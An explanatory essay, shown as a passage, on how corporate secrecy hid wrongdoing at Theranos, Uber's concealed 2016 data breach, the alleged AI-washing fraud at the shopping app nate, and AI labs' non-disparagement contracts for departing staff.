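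Theranos accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and breaking his nondisclosure agreement. Cheung presumably had a similar agreement, since the 2012 draft policy required every employee to sign one. By Shultz's account, the company's lawyers also pressed him to identify other employees who had talked, and private investigators followed him. He told the podcast host Guy Kawasaki that within two days of his meeting with Carreyrou, Theranos's lawyers let him know they had found out about it. He concluded that the investigators' real purpose was to frighten him, because they made little effort to hide.

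Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story* reports that the whistleblower's lawyer had a briefcase stolen from a car. The theft may have been an ordinary break-in, and the report does not connect it to Theranos.

By late 2016 Shultz and his parents had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, and he later put the figure at around $500,000. At one point his parents told him to sign whatever Theranos wanted and get on with his life. For a year and a half he and his grandfather communicated mainly through lawyers, and he missed his grandfather's 95th birthday celebration. Theranos threatened to sue Cheung about a year after she left the company.

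### Why the law was little comfort

Rogal (2021), in *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal*, used the case to examine the legal protection available to whistleblowers in private companies. She identified three sources of protection, which were statutes against retaliating against whistleblowers, trade-secret statutes and general contract law. All three offered Theranos's former staff some protection, but she judged it "neither readily accessible nor certain". In her view, this helped the company, which aggressively obtained and enforced nondisclosure agreements.

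California, where Theranos was based, has a general law protecting employees who disclose unlawful activity at work or refuse to take part in it, as Mak (2021) explains in *Protecting whistleblowers*. But such a law fits best when an employer fires or demotes someone for going to the authorities. Shultz and Cheung had both resigned, and a year later they faced a possible lawsuit over contracts and trade secrets from a company that suspected them of talking to a newspaper.

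Trade-secret law gave them even less to rely on in 2015, because Congress did not add an explicit federal immunity for whistleblowers until the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It based the provision on an earlier draft of *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017), an article that also urged companies to mention the immunity prominently in their nondisclosure agreements.

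A court may refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce a contractual promise of silence that conceals lawbreaking. But the person who made the promise must pay to argue the case before finding out whether a judge agrees. Theranos could therefore do Shultz a great deal of harm with a claim that it might have lost. Rogal called for a more consistent public policy across the three bodies of law, so that private-sector employees could tell in advance whether the law would protect them.

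### How the secrecy broke

According to Dark Daily, Carreyrou later said he could not have broken the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung. The three had worked at different levels of the same laboratory. Shultz knew about the validation reports, Cheung knew about the daily checks, and Rosendorff had overseen the whole operation and taken steps to preserve evidence before he left. Their accounts overlapped enough for a reporter to check them against each other.

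The Wall Street Journal published Carreyrou's article on 15 October 2015. It reported that Theranos did the vast majority of its tests on traditional machines. In the article, a former senior employee said the company was routinely using the Edison for only 15 kinds of test in December 2014. Theranos denied exaggerating its achievements and disputed the figure. According to evidence at trial, the true number was twelve.

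Several trial witnesses said the article was pivotal to their understanding of what the device could do. After it appeared, the company could no longer manage what Walgreens, its main partner, knew. Walgreens was preparing to end the partnership, partly because it had learned the facts from the press. Prosecutors said that Holmes suggested deceiving Walgreens further, and that Balwani replied, "Bad idea. At this point they know."

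The FDA arrived unannounced in August 2015 and CMS in September, before the article appeared, so it cannot have prompted either visit. It is unclear why the FDA came. Mary Pendergast, a former deputy commissioner of the agency, told The Verge that something must have prompted the inspection, but that she did not know what. The FDA called the nanotainer an "uncleared medical device" and moved it to a category with closer oversight. It published its inspection reports on 27 October (Hackett, 2015, *Here's what the FDA found inside Theranos' lab*).

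There is better evidence about why CMS visited. It called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so a complaint was at least part of the reason, and Cheung told jurors that her own complaint led to the investigation.

This is the most important difference from 2013, when the inspectors had the authority to enter Normandy but apparently nobody had given them a reason to ask. Shultz and Cheung knew what was wrong there but had no authority to make Theranos stop. The secrecy lasted until people who knew about the problems reached people with the power to inspect or publish. A routine inspection might eventually have caught the problems anyway, since CMS was due to renew the laboratory's certificate, but the previous one gives little reason to expect that.

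Holmes and Balwani seem to have underestimated the danger that inspections posed. In private messages they boasted that they could "run circles around" the FDA. Once an inspection was under way, they told each other that it was going badly and that they should pray.

### "Immediate jeopardy" and the voided results

CMS finished its on-site inspection on 20 November 2015 and closed the survey on 23 December, after receiving more information from Theranos. On 25 January 2016 it sent the company a 121-page report. The laboratory had failed five of the agency's main conditions, which covered hematology (the study of blood cells and clotting), analytic systems, the laboratory director, the technical supervisor and the testing staff.

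CMS found that the hematology failures posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) quoted the agency's definition of the term as a situation that needs immediate correction because the laboratory's failings have caused, or are likely to cause, serious injury or death. *Theranos Practices 'Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patient Safety,' Government Says* (Nusca, 2016) reported that Theranos could face fines of up to $10,000 a day and lose its certificate.

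This finding almost certainly did not concern the Edison, though people often assume it did. Dark Daily noted that it concerned hematology, including a test of how fast blood clots, and by Carreyrou's account the Edison could run only immunoassays. Theranos was therefore right to say that the finding applied to one specific area. That does little to excuse the company, and it also reflects poorly on the 2013 inspection, because the most serious problem CMS found was apparently with machines Theranos had bought, the kind the earlier inspectors had been free to examine. Either the lab's work had deteriorated since then or those inspectors had missed a problem they could have seen.

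The report did contain damaging evidence about the Edison. Parloff (2016), in *Theranos on the Ropes as Scathing Regulatory Report Is Made Public*, relayed the Journal's finding that 29% of the quality-control checks on Theranos's own devices in October 2014 fell outside the company's acceptable range. This is close to Cheung's estimate of one failure in four for an earlier period. Theranos had stopped using the Edison by July 2015, according to a trial exhibit, so the inspectors could not have watched it test patients and had to rely on its old records. Holmes conceded at trial that the report vindicated the concerns Cheung and Shultz had raised.

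In January CMS released only its covering letter and told KQED that the full list of deficiencies would become "releasable" once it had approved the company's plan of correction. A redacted version came out on 31 March, minutes before the Journal published an analysis of a leaked, unredacted copy.

Theranos's first reply did not satisfy CMS. In its letter of 18 March, the agency said that the reply cited missing exhibits, asserted that certain errors had not affected patients without explaining how the company knew, and showed "a lack of understanding" of the legal requirements.

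Holmes hired Kingshuk Das as laboratory director. When he told her that the Edison was detecting a prostate marker in women, she offered explanations that prosecutors called implausible. After reviewing the quality-control data for 2014 and 2015, Das concluded that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use" and had apparently never worked. Holmes blamed poor laboratory practice instead. In the assessment it sent to CMS, Theranos nevertheless accepted a possible effect on patients for every test the laboratory had reported from an Edison.

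In March 2016 Theranos voided two years of Edison results, 50,000 to 60,000 in total. The public learned of this in May, when the Journal reported it from anonymous sources and a spokeswoman confirmed it to Fortune (Huddleston (2016), in *Theranos Has Thrown Out Two Years of Blood-Test Results*). Holmes later argued that jurors should not have heard about the voiding, because the company had acted out of caution and the law discourages using safety improvements as proof of guilt. The appeals court disagreed. It upheld the trial judge's implicit finding that Theranos had not voided the results voluntarily, and regarded the voiding as an admission that they had always been unreliable.

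Theranos closed its laboratory in late 2016 and dissolved in 2018. Nobody is likely to find out how many of its patients received wrong results. When a grand jury demanded a working copy of the laboratory's database, Theranos supplied one that the government could not open. Four days later it took the original out of service, making the data unrecoverable. The trial judge blamed the loss on deliberate actions by others, including the company's lawyers, not on the government.

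## Uber: a data breach hidden with a nondisclosure agreement

In late 2016, about thirty people at the ride-hailing company Uber learned that hackers had copied the personal data of millions of customers and drivers. Unlike the former Theranos employees who went to a reporter and to regulators, they did not tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for a year, although the consumer-protection agency was investigating Uber's data security at the time. In October 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, whose department was responsible for protecting the data, of two felonies for hiding the breach.

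### An open investigation

In May 2014 a hacker found a digital key to Uber's storage on Amazon's cloud service. An Uber engineer had mistakenly left the key publicly readable on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The hacker took the names and license numbers of about 50,000 drivers, according to *Opening Brief for Appellant Joseph Sullivan*, by Sullivan's appeal lawyers Cariello, Swaminathan and Hammonds (2023). Uber disclosed this breach in early 2015. The FTC then began investigating how the company stored personal data and whether it had made deceptive claims about its security.

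Uber hired Sullivan that April. He had prosecuted computer crime for the federal government and run security at Facebook. At Uber, he expanded the security team from around 10 people to more than 100. In August 2016 he also became a deputy general counsel. By then he was "very involved" in Uber's response to the FTC, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. He gave a presentation to the agency's staff and supervised the preparation of at least two of Uber's official statements. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC about Uber's security, including how it stored access keys and encrypted data.

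### The second breach

Ten days later, Sullivan received an email from someone using a pseudonym who claimed to have found "a major vulnerability". The previous month, two hackers had broken into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same type of key and used it to download unencrypted data, including about 600,000 driver's license numbers. The stolen records covered about 57 million users and drivers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation* (2023).

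Uber's response team kept a log, which prosecutors later showed to the jury. Sullivan wrote in it that the breach "may also play very badly based on previous assertions". A witness explained that "previous assertions" meant what Uber had told the FTC about access to data and encryption. Another entry read, "Joe was just deposed on this specific topic". Sullivan also wrote that the team needed to keep the matter "tightly controlled". John Flynn, who reported to him, testified that Sullivan told him, "This can't get out."

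A security department has good reason to restrict news of a weakness until it is fixed, because other hackers could exploit it. That reason ends once the weakness is fixed, and it never justified keeping the news from the company's general counsel.

### The payment and the false promise

The hackers wanted a six-figure sum. Uber already had a bug bounty program, which paid outsiders for finding and reporting security flaws. In its first 100 days, the program had paid $345,000 for more than 160 flaws. The usual maximum was $10,000 per flaw, but the hackers received $100,000.

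Craig Clark, a lawyer who reported to Sullivan, testified that after the team learned about the license numbers, Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Clark took this as an instruction. He developed a theory that Uber could treat the hackers as its employees or agents and so avoid the laws that require companies to disclose a breach. Sullivan then told him, "we're going to treat it as a bug bounty". Prosecutors had given Clark immunity in exchange for his testimony, so he had some reason to blame his boss.

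In return for the money, the hackers signed an NDA. They promised not to tell anyone about the vulnerabilities or their dealings with Uber, and Uber promised not to seek civil or criminal remedies against them. The hackers also promised in the agreement that they "did not take or store any data" during their research.

The agreement's promise that the hackers had taken no data was false. The response team knew this, because Uber was paying the hackers partly to delete the data they had downloaded. Clark testified that the promise was "Joe's idea" and that when he pointed out that it was incorrect, Sullivan told him that "it would stay". Jurors also saw edits to the agreement attributed to Sullivan.

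Besides keeping true information private, as an ordinary NDA does, this one created a false record. A lawyer or auditor who read it later would have concluded that two researchers had found a flaw and taken no data.

The hackers first signed the nondisclosure agreement with pseudonyms. Uber's investigators then identified them as Brandon Glover, a 19-year-old in Florida, and Vasile Mereacre, a 20-year-old in Toronto, who signed again with their real names. Sullivan's lawyers stress that the agreement worked, since nobody exposed the data.

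### Who knew

Cariello and colleagues count 25 members of the security team who worked on the breach, plus two in-house lawyers and three communications staff who heard about it. With one important exception, the people best placed to inform the FTC knew much less.

| Person or group | What they knew |
| --- | --- |
| Travis Kalanick, chief executive until 2017 | Knew of the breach and the agreement; by Sullivan's account, he approved the payment |
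| Craig Clark, lawyer on Sullivan's team | Knew of the breach and helped draft the NDA |
| Uber's general counsel | Not informed by Sullivan |
| Lawyers answering the FTC | Disputed |
| Dara Khosrowshahi, chief executive from autumn 2017 | Received a false account from Sullivan before learning the truth |
| The FTC and the public | Nothing until November 2017 |

The dispute over whether Sullivan hid the breach from the lawyers on the FTC investigation is hard to resolve. The U.S. Attorney's Office says he kept working with the lawyers who were handling or overseeing the investigation but told none of them about the breach. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), say one of the two in-house lawyers who knew about the breach was managing the FTC case. They could both be right if that lawyer learned of it from someone other than Sullivan.

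The Ninth Circuit said that Sullivan did not inform the general counsel of the payment or the agreement, "despite telling other employees to the contrary". He also wrote in the log that he was "communicating directly to the A Team", a nickname for the senior executives under Kalanick. A colleague who believed this would have assumed that the right people were deciding what to tell the FTC. Theranos had kept staff from learning about one another's work, whereas many of Sullivan's colleagues knew about the breach but may have been wrong about who else knew. Sullivan's lawyers argue instead that nobody suggested telling the FTC because the team had resolved the problem so thoroughly.

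Meanwhile Uber kept telling the FTC that it encrypted its private data on Amazon's service. The appeals court wrote that Sullivan approved these statements even though the breach had shown that some of the data was unencrypted. Cariello and colleagues respond that he did not draft or sign Uber's submissions and had not even read some of them. Uber reached a preliminary settlement with the agency without disclosing the breach. The U.S. Attorney's Office dates the settlement to the summer of 2016, before the breach, but presumably meant 2017.

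### How the new management found out

In 2017, several Uber directors formed a committee to investigate how Kalanick was running the company, and it came across the hidden 2016 breach incidentally. Sullivan told the committee's investigators that he had kept Kalanick informed "from day 1 to conclusion" and that the legal department was responsible for deciding whether to report the breach. In their later petition, Swaminathan and colleagues place the investigation after the new chief executive's arrival, but they also describe the discovery as incidental.

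Khosrowshahi took over that autumn and asked Sullivan what had happened. Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had not downloaded any data. He also misstated when Uber had paid them and left out how much it had paid and the scale of the breach. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he lied again to the outside lawyers Uber had hired to investigate.

When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and Clark, and in November 2017 Uber disclosed the breach to the FTC and the public. Khosrowshahi later testified that paying to protect customers' data had been "absolutely right", but that not disclosing the breach had been wrong. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of the settlement and prepared a new one with additional reporting obligations.

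The change of management probably mattered a great deal. Kalanick had known about the breach for months and would have had to explain his own silence if he disclosed it. Khosrowshahi had no part in the decision to hide it, so he had much less to lose by disclosing it. Without the investigation into Kalanick, the secret might have lasted much longer, because the hackers had promised to keep quiet and Sullivan's colleagues apparently considered the matter closed.

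### The two offences

Prosecutors charged Sullivan in September 2020. They later added three counts of wire fraud but dropped them before trial. The jury convicted him of the two remaining offences.

A person obstructs a federal agency's proceeding if they know about it and "corruptly" try to influence or impede it. Under the statute, "corruptly" includes withholding or concealing information for an improper purpose. Jurors had heard about Sullivan's recent testimony, his comments on secrecy, the unusually large payment and the false sentence in the NDA.

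Misprision of a felony means knowing that someone has committed a federal felony, failing to report it to the authorities and taking an active step to conceal it. The felony here was the hackers' break-in, and Mereacre had pleaded guilty to computer crime in 2019. The trial judge, William Orrick, held that the $100,000 payment and the hackers' promise of secrecy could count as active steps.

Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. According to *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026), Orrick called the prosecution "unprecedented" but warned that a defendant in a similar case tomorrow would go to prison even with "the character of Pope Francis".

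At the same hearing, Orrick also rejected part of the prosecution's story. *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, 2026) quotes him as saying that the NDA "wasn't an act of a coverup" but part of solving the problem. Four months earlier, he had ruled that a rational juror could see the agreement as a way to avoid further attention from the FTC. The two positions are compatible because he had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution in the earlier ruling. His remark is convincing about the promise to delete the data, which protected drivers, but it is harder to apply to the false statement that the hackers had taken no data, which protected only Uber and its staff.

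### Could an agreement make the hack legal afterwards?

Sullivan's main defence to the misprision charge was that there was no felony to report. Federal law makes it a crime to access a protected computer "without authorization", and the computer's owner decides whom to authorize. His lawyers argued that Uber had authorized the hackers' access through the bug bounty agreement, and that even if this was legally wrong, Sullivan had reasonably believed it. Clark testified that a bug bounty, "by definition", would not be considered a data breach. At the time, nobody had been convicted of hacking after reaching such an agreement.

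Courthouse News reported that Judge Margaret McKeown called this argument "troubling" at the appeal hearing and noted that the hackers had not qualified for the program before the hack. On 13 March 2025, the court unanimously upheld both convictions in an opinion she wrote. It amended the opinion and refused to rehear the case on 12 November 2025.

McKeown begins with the wording of the statute, which forbids a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization. Because the verb is in the present tense, the person must have permission at the moment of access. Glover and Mereacre did not, and their conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA".

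She also pointed out that retroactive permission would harm both companies and researchers. Hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on a contract that made the theft legal. A company could also withdraw an honest researcher's permission after the work was done, which would make lawful work a crime. The court did not decide whether a bug bounty program can authorize qualified researchers in advance.

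The court relied partly on the agreement's false sentence to determine what Sullivan believed. McKeown reasoned that if he had really thought the agreement made the break-in legal, it would have described the break-in accurately. A year later, Sullivan was still referring to an "unauthorized" party in an email to Khosrowshahi.

### Did Sullivan have a duty to tell the FTC?

On the obstruction charge, Sullivan argued that he could not be guilty of withholding information unless he personally had a legal duty to disclose it. The appeals court did not decide whether he was right. Nobody disputed that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC, and the court concluded that jurors could not reasonably have found that Sullivan hid the breach without also finding that he caused Uber to violate that duty. It also rejected his argument that informing Kalanick was enough. An employee can therefore be criminally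 responsible for a company's failure to disclose a breach even if the chief executive knows about it.

In March 2026, Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court on a narrower point (no. 25-1082), arguing that jurors must be explicitly instructed to find a "nexus", meaning that the defendant's conduct had the natural and probable effect of obstructing the proceeding. The government had conceded during the appeal that the law requires a nexus, but maintained that the instructions in his case covered it implicitly. His lawyers replied that the FTC had never asked about the bug bounty program, and that an agency witness had called it not "particularly relevant" to the investigation. But the FTC rewrote its complaint against Uber after learning about this breach, although the program in general may not have been particularly relevant.

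The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, without comment (*Order List*, 2026). The convictions therefore stand, but the refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with the Ninth Circuit.

### One defendant for a shared decision

Sullivan stood trial alone, and he has a reasonable complaint that others were also responsible. By his account, Clark gave the legal advice and Kalanick approved the deal. Clark did advise that Uber could treat the incident as an authorized bug bounty if it secured the data, confirmed that nobody had spread it and obtained an NDA. Clark believed the team had met those conditions. A member of the security team could not recall anyone telling Sullivan that Uber had to report the breach.

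Clark's advice helps Sullivan less than it first appears to. Clark worked for Sullivan and testified that he had developed the theory at Sullivan's direction. Sullivan had prosecuted computer crime and was a deputy general counsel, so he was unusually able to judge whether the theory was sound. Neither Clark's advice nor Kalanick's approval explains why Sullivan told colleagues that the general counsel knew, or why he misled Khosrowshahi.

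Lawyers for Uber's former security chief call the verdict a "frightening precedent" for other security staff. In their 2025 request for a rehearing, they warned that chief security officers could face prison for how they choose to handle an incident (Dinzeo, 2025, *Former Uber security chief asks US court to rehear data breach cover-up*). Two industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Security Innovation Network, filed a brief in the appeal.

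The obstruction verdict poses little risk to a security chief who informs the general counsel and gives the regulator accurate answers. The misprision ruling is more worrying for the profession, because companies often negotiate with people who have already broken in, and confidentiality was a normal condition of Uber's bounty payments. If the original access was a felony, a security chief who pays for silence and never reports it may meet much of the definition of misprision, even if the contract contains no false statement. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the chief knew the access was a serious federal crime, which was easier with Sullivan because he used to prosecute such cases.

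## nate: an AI start-up that called its automation rate a trade secret

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called nate, with defrauding investors. They allege that he told investors AI was completing the app's purchases when people were doing it by hand, and told his staff that the app's automation rate was a trade secret. This is the closest parallel among AI companies to Holmes's testimony that trade secrecy kept her from disclosing Theranos's commercial machines. Holmes's conviction stands, but the allegations against Saniger are unproven, and he pleaded not guilty in December 2025.

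### What the app promised

Saniger founded the company in 2018 and opened the app to the public in July 2020. A customer who found a pair of sneakers on a retailer's website could open nate and press "buy". The app would then choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. Customers paid $1 per transaction, according to The Information, a technology news site.

A programmer can fairly easily automate purchases at a single shop by writing a simple program, or "bot", to click that shop's buttons. The bot stops working when the shop changes its pages, and nate promised a service that would work on every shopping site. Saniger told investors that nate's AI would understand web pages and use them as a human shopper does. DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025), a law firm's summary of the charges, explains that he presented AI as more scalable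 and profitable than bots, which cost more and are easily detected by retailers.

An automation rate is the share of orders that software completes without human help. If 100 customers press "buy" and workers have to finish seven of the purchases, the rate is 93%. At a fee of $1 per order, the company collects $100 and pays for labour on seven orders. At a rate of zero, it collects the same $100 but pays for labour on all 100 orders, and it has to hire more workers as it gains customers. The rate therefore showed investors whether the company relied mainly on software or on workers to complete its orders.

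### 93% and "effectively zero"

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Saniger on the day prosecutors announced the charges. According to the SEC's complaint (2025), a venture capital fund, "Investor A", was checking nate's claims in early 2020 when one of its employees asked Saniger for the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". On about 28 February he replied that success ranged "from 93% to 97%", and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most to nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that workers were then completing virtually every order by hand. The fund invested $4 million five weeks after his reply.

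The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put nate's true automation rate at "effectively zero percent" in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. The SEC cites an 11 June 2021 message in which an employee working on automation told Saniger the rate was "essentially zero". That month nate closed a second funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors.

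The two figures may measure different things. Saniger had asked the fund to consider "the automation piece only", to leave aside problems such as refused credit cards, and to assume that nate's users represented the entire world. On a generous reading, he was estimating how well the software would do under those conditions, not how many real orders it was completing. If software attempts one order in 100 and succeeds in 95% of its attempts, a company can truthfully report a 95% success rate while people complete nearly all the orders.

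Saniger's lawyers may argue something like this, but it fits poorly with the fund's question, which was about "today" and about human involvement. The SEC also alleges that nate had no functional AI model for the app at that point. If so, a success rate would have had little to measure.

The press reported a less extreme figure for the following year. Gizmodo's *CEO Faces Fraud Charge After AI Shopping App Allegedly Found Using Humans* quotes The Information's finding that nate handled between 60% and 100% of transactions manually throughout 2021, so software must have completed up to 40% at some point. According to the SEC, the app began to process a significant portion of orders with bots in autumn 2021. Prosecutors allege that Saniger ordered these bots for the holiday season after repeatedly telling people that nate did not use them. The government's figure of "effectively zero" therefore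 applies to the period when he was raising most of the money, and would not fairly describe all automation at nate in late 2021.

According to prosecutors, Saniger acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never completed purchases consistently. Two people familiar with the technology told The Information that the software had trouble finding the right buttons on a page without setting off the trackers that retailers use to block bots. By the time of the indictment, Amazon, OpenAI and Google had introduced AI agents that they marketed as able to shop. The idea was a few years early, which probably made it easier for investors to believe that nate had already made it work.

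### The people who placed the orders

Prosecutors allege that nate used hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines, whom it called "purchasing assistants", to go to retailers' websites and type in customers' details. The Information reported that the contractors sometimes placed an order hours after the customer had pressed "buy".

After a deadly tropical storm struck the Philippines in October 2021, nate opened a second call centre in Romania to deal with the backlog, according to the indictment as reported in CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*. The backlog suggests that workers in the Philippines, rather than the New York company's software, were doing much of the work.

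The charges concern what Saniger told investors about the human workers. Using them was not itself an offence, and many AI companies pay people to label data or correct a model's output. White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, another law firm's summary, adds that he allegedly told the contractors to remove any reference to nate from their social media.

### How Saniger allegedly hid the rate

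The SEC alleges that engineering leads regularly updated Saniger on the AI and told him at various times that it did not yet work. He allegedly told the automation engineers not to tell other employees its status, so most of the staff could not tell how far along it was. This compartmentalization was harder to excuse than Theranos's. Keeping chemists and engineers apart could at least protect a design, but hiding from colleagues whether the product works does not.

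Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the company's internal "automation rate dashboard", told employees to keep the rate secret and gave "false explanations" for the secrecy, including that the data was a trade secret.

nate's claim that its automation rate was a trade secret has some legal basis. Information about what doesn't work can be a trade secret, and a competitor planning a similar app would have liked to know that nate's engineers were failing. But the percentage alone would have taught a competitor nothing about how to build the software.

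Saniger's email to Investor A makes the trade-secret explanation harder to accept. If the government is right, he considered the automation rate too sensitive to share with most of his staff, yet answered a question about it from a fund that had not yet invested. If he had really been worried about competitors, he would have been at least as careful with the fund. His behavior makes more sense if he feared that someone would compare the two numbers.

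Calling the automation rate a trade secret may also have reassured people. An employee who heard that the figure was a valuable secret could easily have assumed it was high.

### The investor tests

Saniger arranged for an employee of Investor A to use the app to buy something from an online retailer, and the purchase appeared to go through as promised. The SEC alleges that he required engineers to stand by during such demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later.

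The Information, quoted by Gizmodo, reported that when Paul Hudson of the investment firm Glade Brook ordered Levi's jeans through nate, Saniger told colleagues in a company chat channel that the order needed processing right away. After the storm in the Philippines, prosecutors allege, he had workers put investors' orders first, so investors probably never noticed the delays.

In the Theranos demonstrations, the machine in front of the visitor ran no test, whereas nate's purchase was real and the investor could expect the jeans to arrive. If the allegations are true, the deception was only about who had filled in the form, which a customer cannot tell from a successful order. An investor who had borrowed a friend's account and timed a few orders would probably have learned more than from arranged demonstrations, because the friend's address would not have been on the list. Saniger had told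 another fund that the average order took ten seconds, and a person typing in an address and card number would need much longer.

### Why one number mattered so much

Exposing Theranos took several people with laboratory experience. At nate, anyone who compared the sales pitch with the dashboard could have seen the contradiction without technical training, whether they were an employee preparing slides for investors, a director, or an investor who insisted on seeing the figures.

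Many people already knew part of the truth. The contractors knew that they were placing orders by hand, but each of them could have thought they were only handling exceptions. Saniger himself told investors that the AI failed in some "edge cases". The automation engineers knew that the AI did not work, though they may not have known what he was telling investors. Those on standby during demonstrations must have had a fair idea of what he was saying. Restricting the dashboard mattered most for people who had heard the pitch but did not know the automation rate.

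Investor A asked the right question and tested the product, but made the mistake of accepting the chief executive's answer without asking for the records behind it. Gizmodo had little sympathy for the investors, since venture capitalists are supposed to investigate before they invest. Even if an investor could have checked further, the law does not excuse a false answer. The D&O Diary (2025), a blog on executives' legal liability, points out that federal securities law applies to private companies too, and calls the alleged scheme "garden-variety fraud" with an AI theme.

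### How the press came to question the claim

The Information published its first article on nate, by Malique Morris, in June 2022. Two people with direct knowledge of the company's practices said workers in the Philippines had entered data by hand for a significant portion of transactions in 2021. A person with direct knowledge of the fundraising said nate had not disclosed this to at least some potential investors. Morris could therefore compare what the company did with what it told investors. The restricted dashboard made it difficult for most employees to do the same.

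Morris also spoke to two people with direct access to an internal dashboard of transaction data, who described a promotion in late 2021 that gave new customers $50 to spend. Users exploited it by opening several accounts, and orders surged, then fell back when the promotion ended. This may not have been the dashboard that showed the automation rate, but people with access to nate's internal figures were willing to talk.

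According to White & Case, Saniger allegedly told investors after the article appeared that the workers were merely "human-in-the-loop" contractors who dealt with payment risks, labelled data, helped to train the software and handled edge cases. Many AI companies do use people in this way. The explanation would have been roughly true at an automation rate of 95% but false at zero, so an investor could hardly have refuted it without knowing the rate.

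The company never completed its next funding round. The Information later reported that nate had laid off at least 30 of its nearly 150 employees. The site also reported that nate had stopped processing payments and cut most of the remaining staff. It stopped operating in January 2023. The SEC says the company returned nothing to shareholders, who had put in more than $42 million.

### The criminal and civil cases

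Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors also want him to forfeit any proceeds of the alleged fraud. He is free on a $250,000 bond and allowed to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). When he pleaded not guilty, neither case had produced a finding against him.

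In the civil case, the SEC wants Saniger to give up his profits, pay penalties and be barred by the court from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC has less to prove than the prosecutors, who must show beyond reasonable doubt that he meant to deceive. It needs only to show that its account is more likely true than not, and part of its case covers negligent misstatements as well as deliberate ones. The message about a rate of "essentially zero" is strong evidence of what Saniger knew in June 2021. It is weaker evidence of what he knew in February 2020, when he gave the 93% to 97% answer. For that period, the SEC relies mainly on what his engineers were telling him.

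White & Case contrasts the charges with the SEC's treatment of Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company that also called a product fully automated without disclosing that it needed people. In January 2025 Presto settled on the basis of negligence, without admitting or denying the findings, and paid no penalty. White & Case, which represented Presto, attributes the difference to prosecutors' growing confidence in AI cases. The alleged concealment at nate may explain as much of the difference, since the firm's account of Presto mentions no staged tests or orders to keep employees quiet.

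### An incentive that can run the other way

Saniger ran a small company and had strong reason to exaggerate what its AI could do. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may sometimes have reason to understate or hide what a model can do, for example to avoid regulators' attention or to keep competitors from learning how far ahead it is. Outsiders can often detect exaggeration by using the product, and nate's customers could at least notice that their orders were hours late. Outsiders can't use an unreleased model, so to learn what it can do they would depend even more on the company's internal test results and on the people allowed to see them.

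## Contracts that stop AI staff from speaking: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The employees who build and test an unreleased AI model know the most about it, but many have signed contracts that forbid them to criticize their employer, in some cases for life. OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose their equity, often worth millions of dollars, if they did not sign such a contract. By November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind were protesting against a similar clause. Meta went further and obtained an order against a former executive who had written a memoir.

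These contracts do not prove that any of the companies had wrongdoing to hide. Employers often ask departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, usually to avoid a public quarrel, and a company that gives everyone the same form cannot know what each of them might say. No court has found that OpenAI, Google or Meta used these clauses to conceal an offence. But because of the clauses, an outsider who hears no complaints from former staff can't tell whether they have none or have promised not to voice them.

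### OpenAI's exit agreement

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, revealed OpenAI's exit agreement in May 2024. She wrote, in a summary that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that its nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms forbade former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives.

The agreement also forbade former employees to acknowledge that it existed. This ban mainly protected the non-disparagement clause rather than trade secrets, since a competitor learns nothing about a model from hearing that its makers may not criticize the company. Under OpenAI's terms, a former researcher would breach the agreement even by telling a reporter "I'm not allowed to answer that," which would give the reporter a reason to ask someone else. The ban also made it risky for departing employees to ask former colleagues what they had signed.

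According to Piper, employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had earned by working there for a set time. A company offering severance normally pays something extra in exchange for a promise of silence, and an employee who declines is no worse off. OpenAI was instead threatening to take back pay that its staff had already earned.

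This threat was probably strongest for the people who knew the most. Early employees and senior staff would usually have more equity than recent hires and know more about how the company made its decisions. OpenAI's value was also rising quickly, which raised the cost of refusing.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign because he wanted to remain free to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. The New York Times put it at about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo said the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

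The last two figures suggest that the family had about $2 million in total and that refusing to sign would have left them with roughly $300,000. If he signed, he would keep all of it in exchange for his silence. Refusing gave him only the right to say things he might never have wanted to say and newspapers might have ignored.

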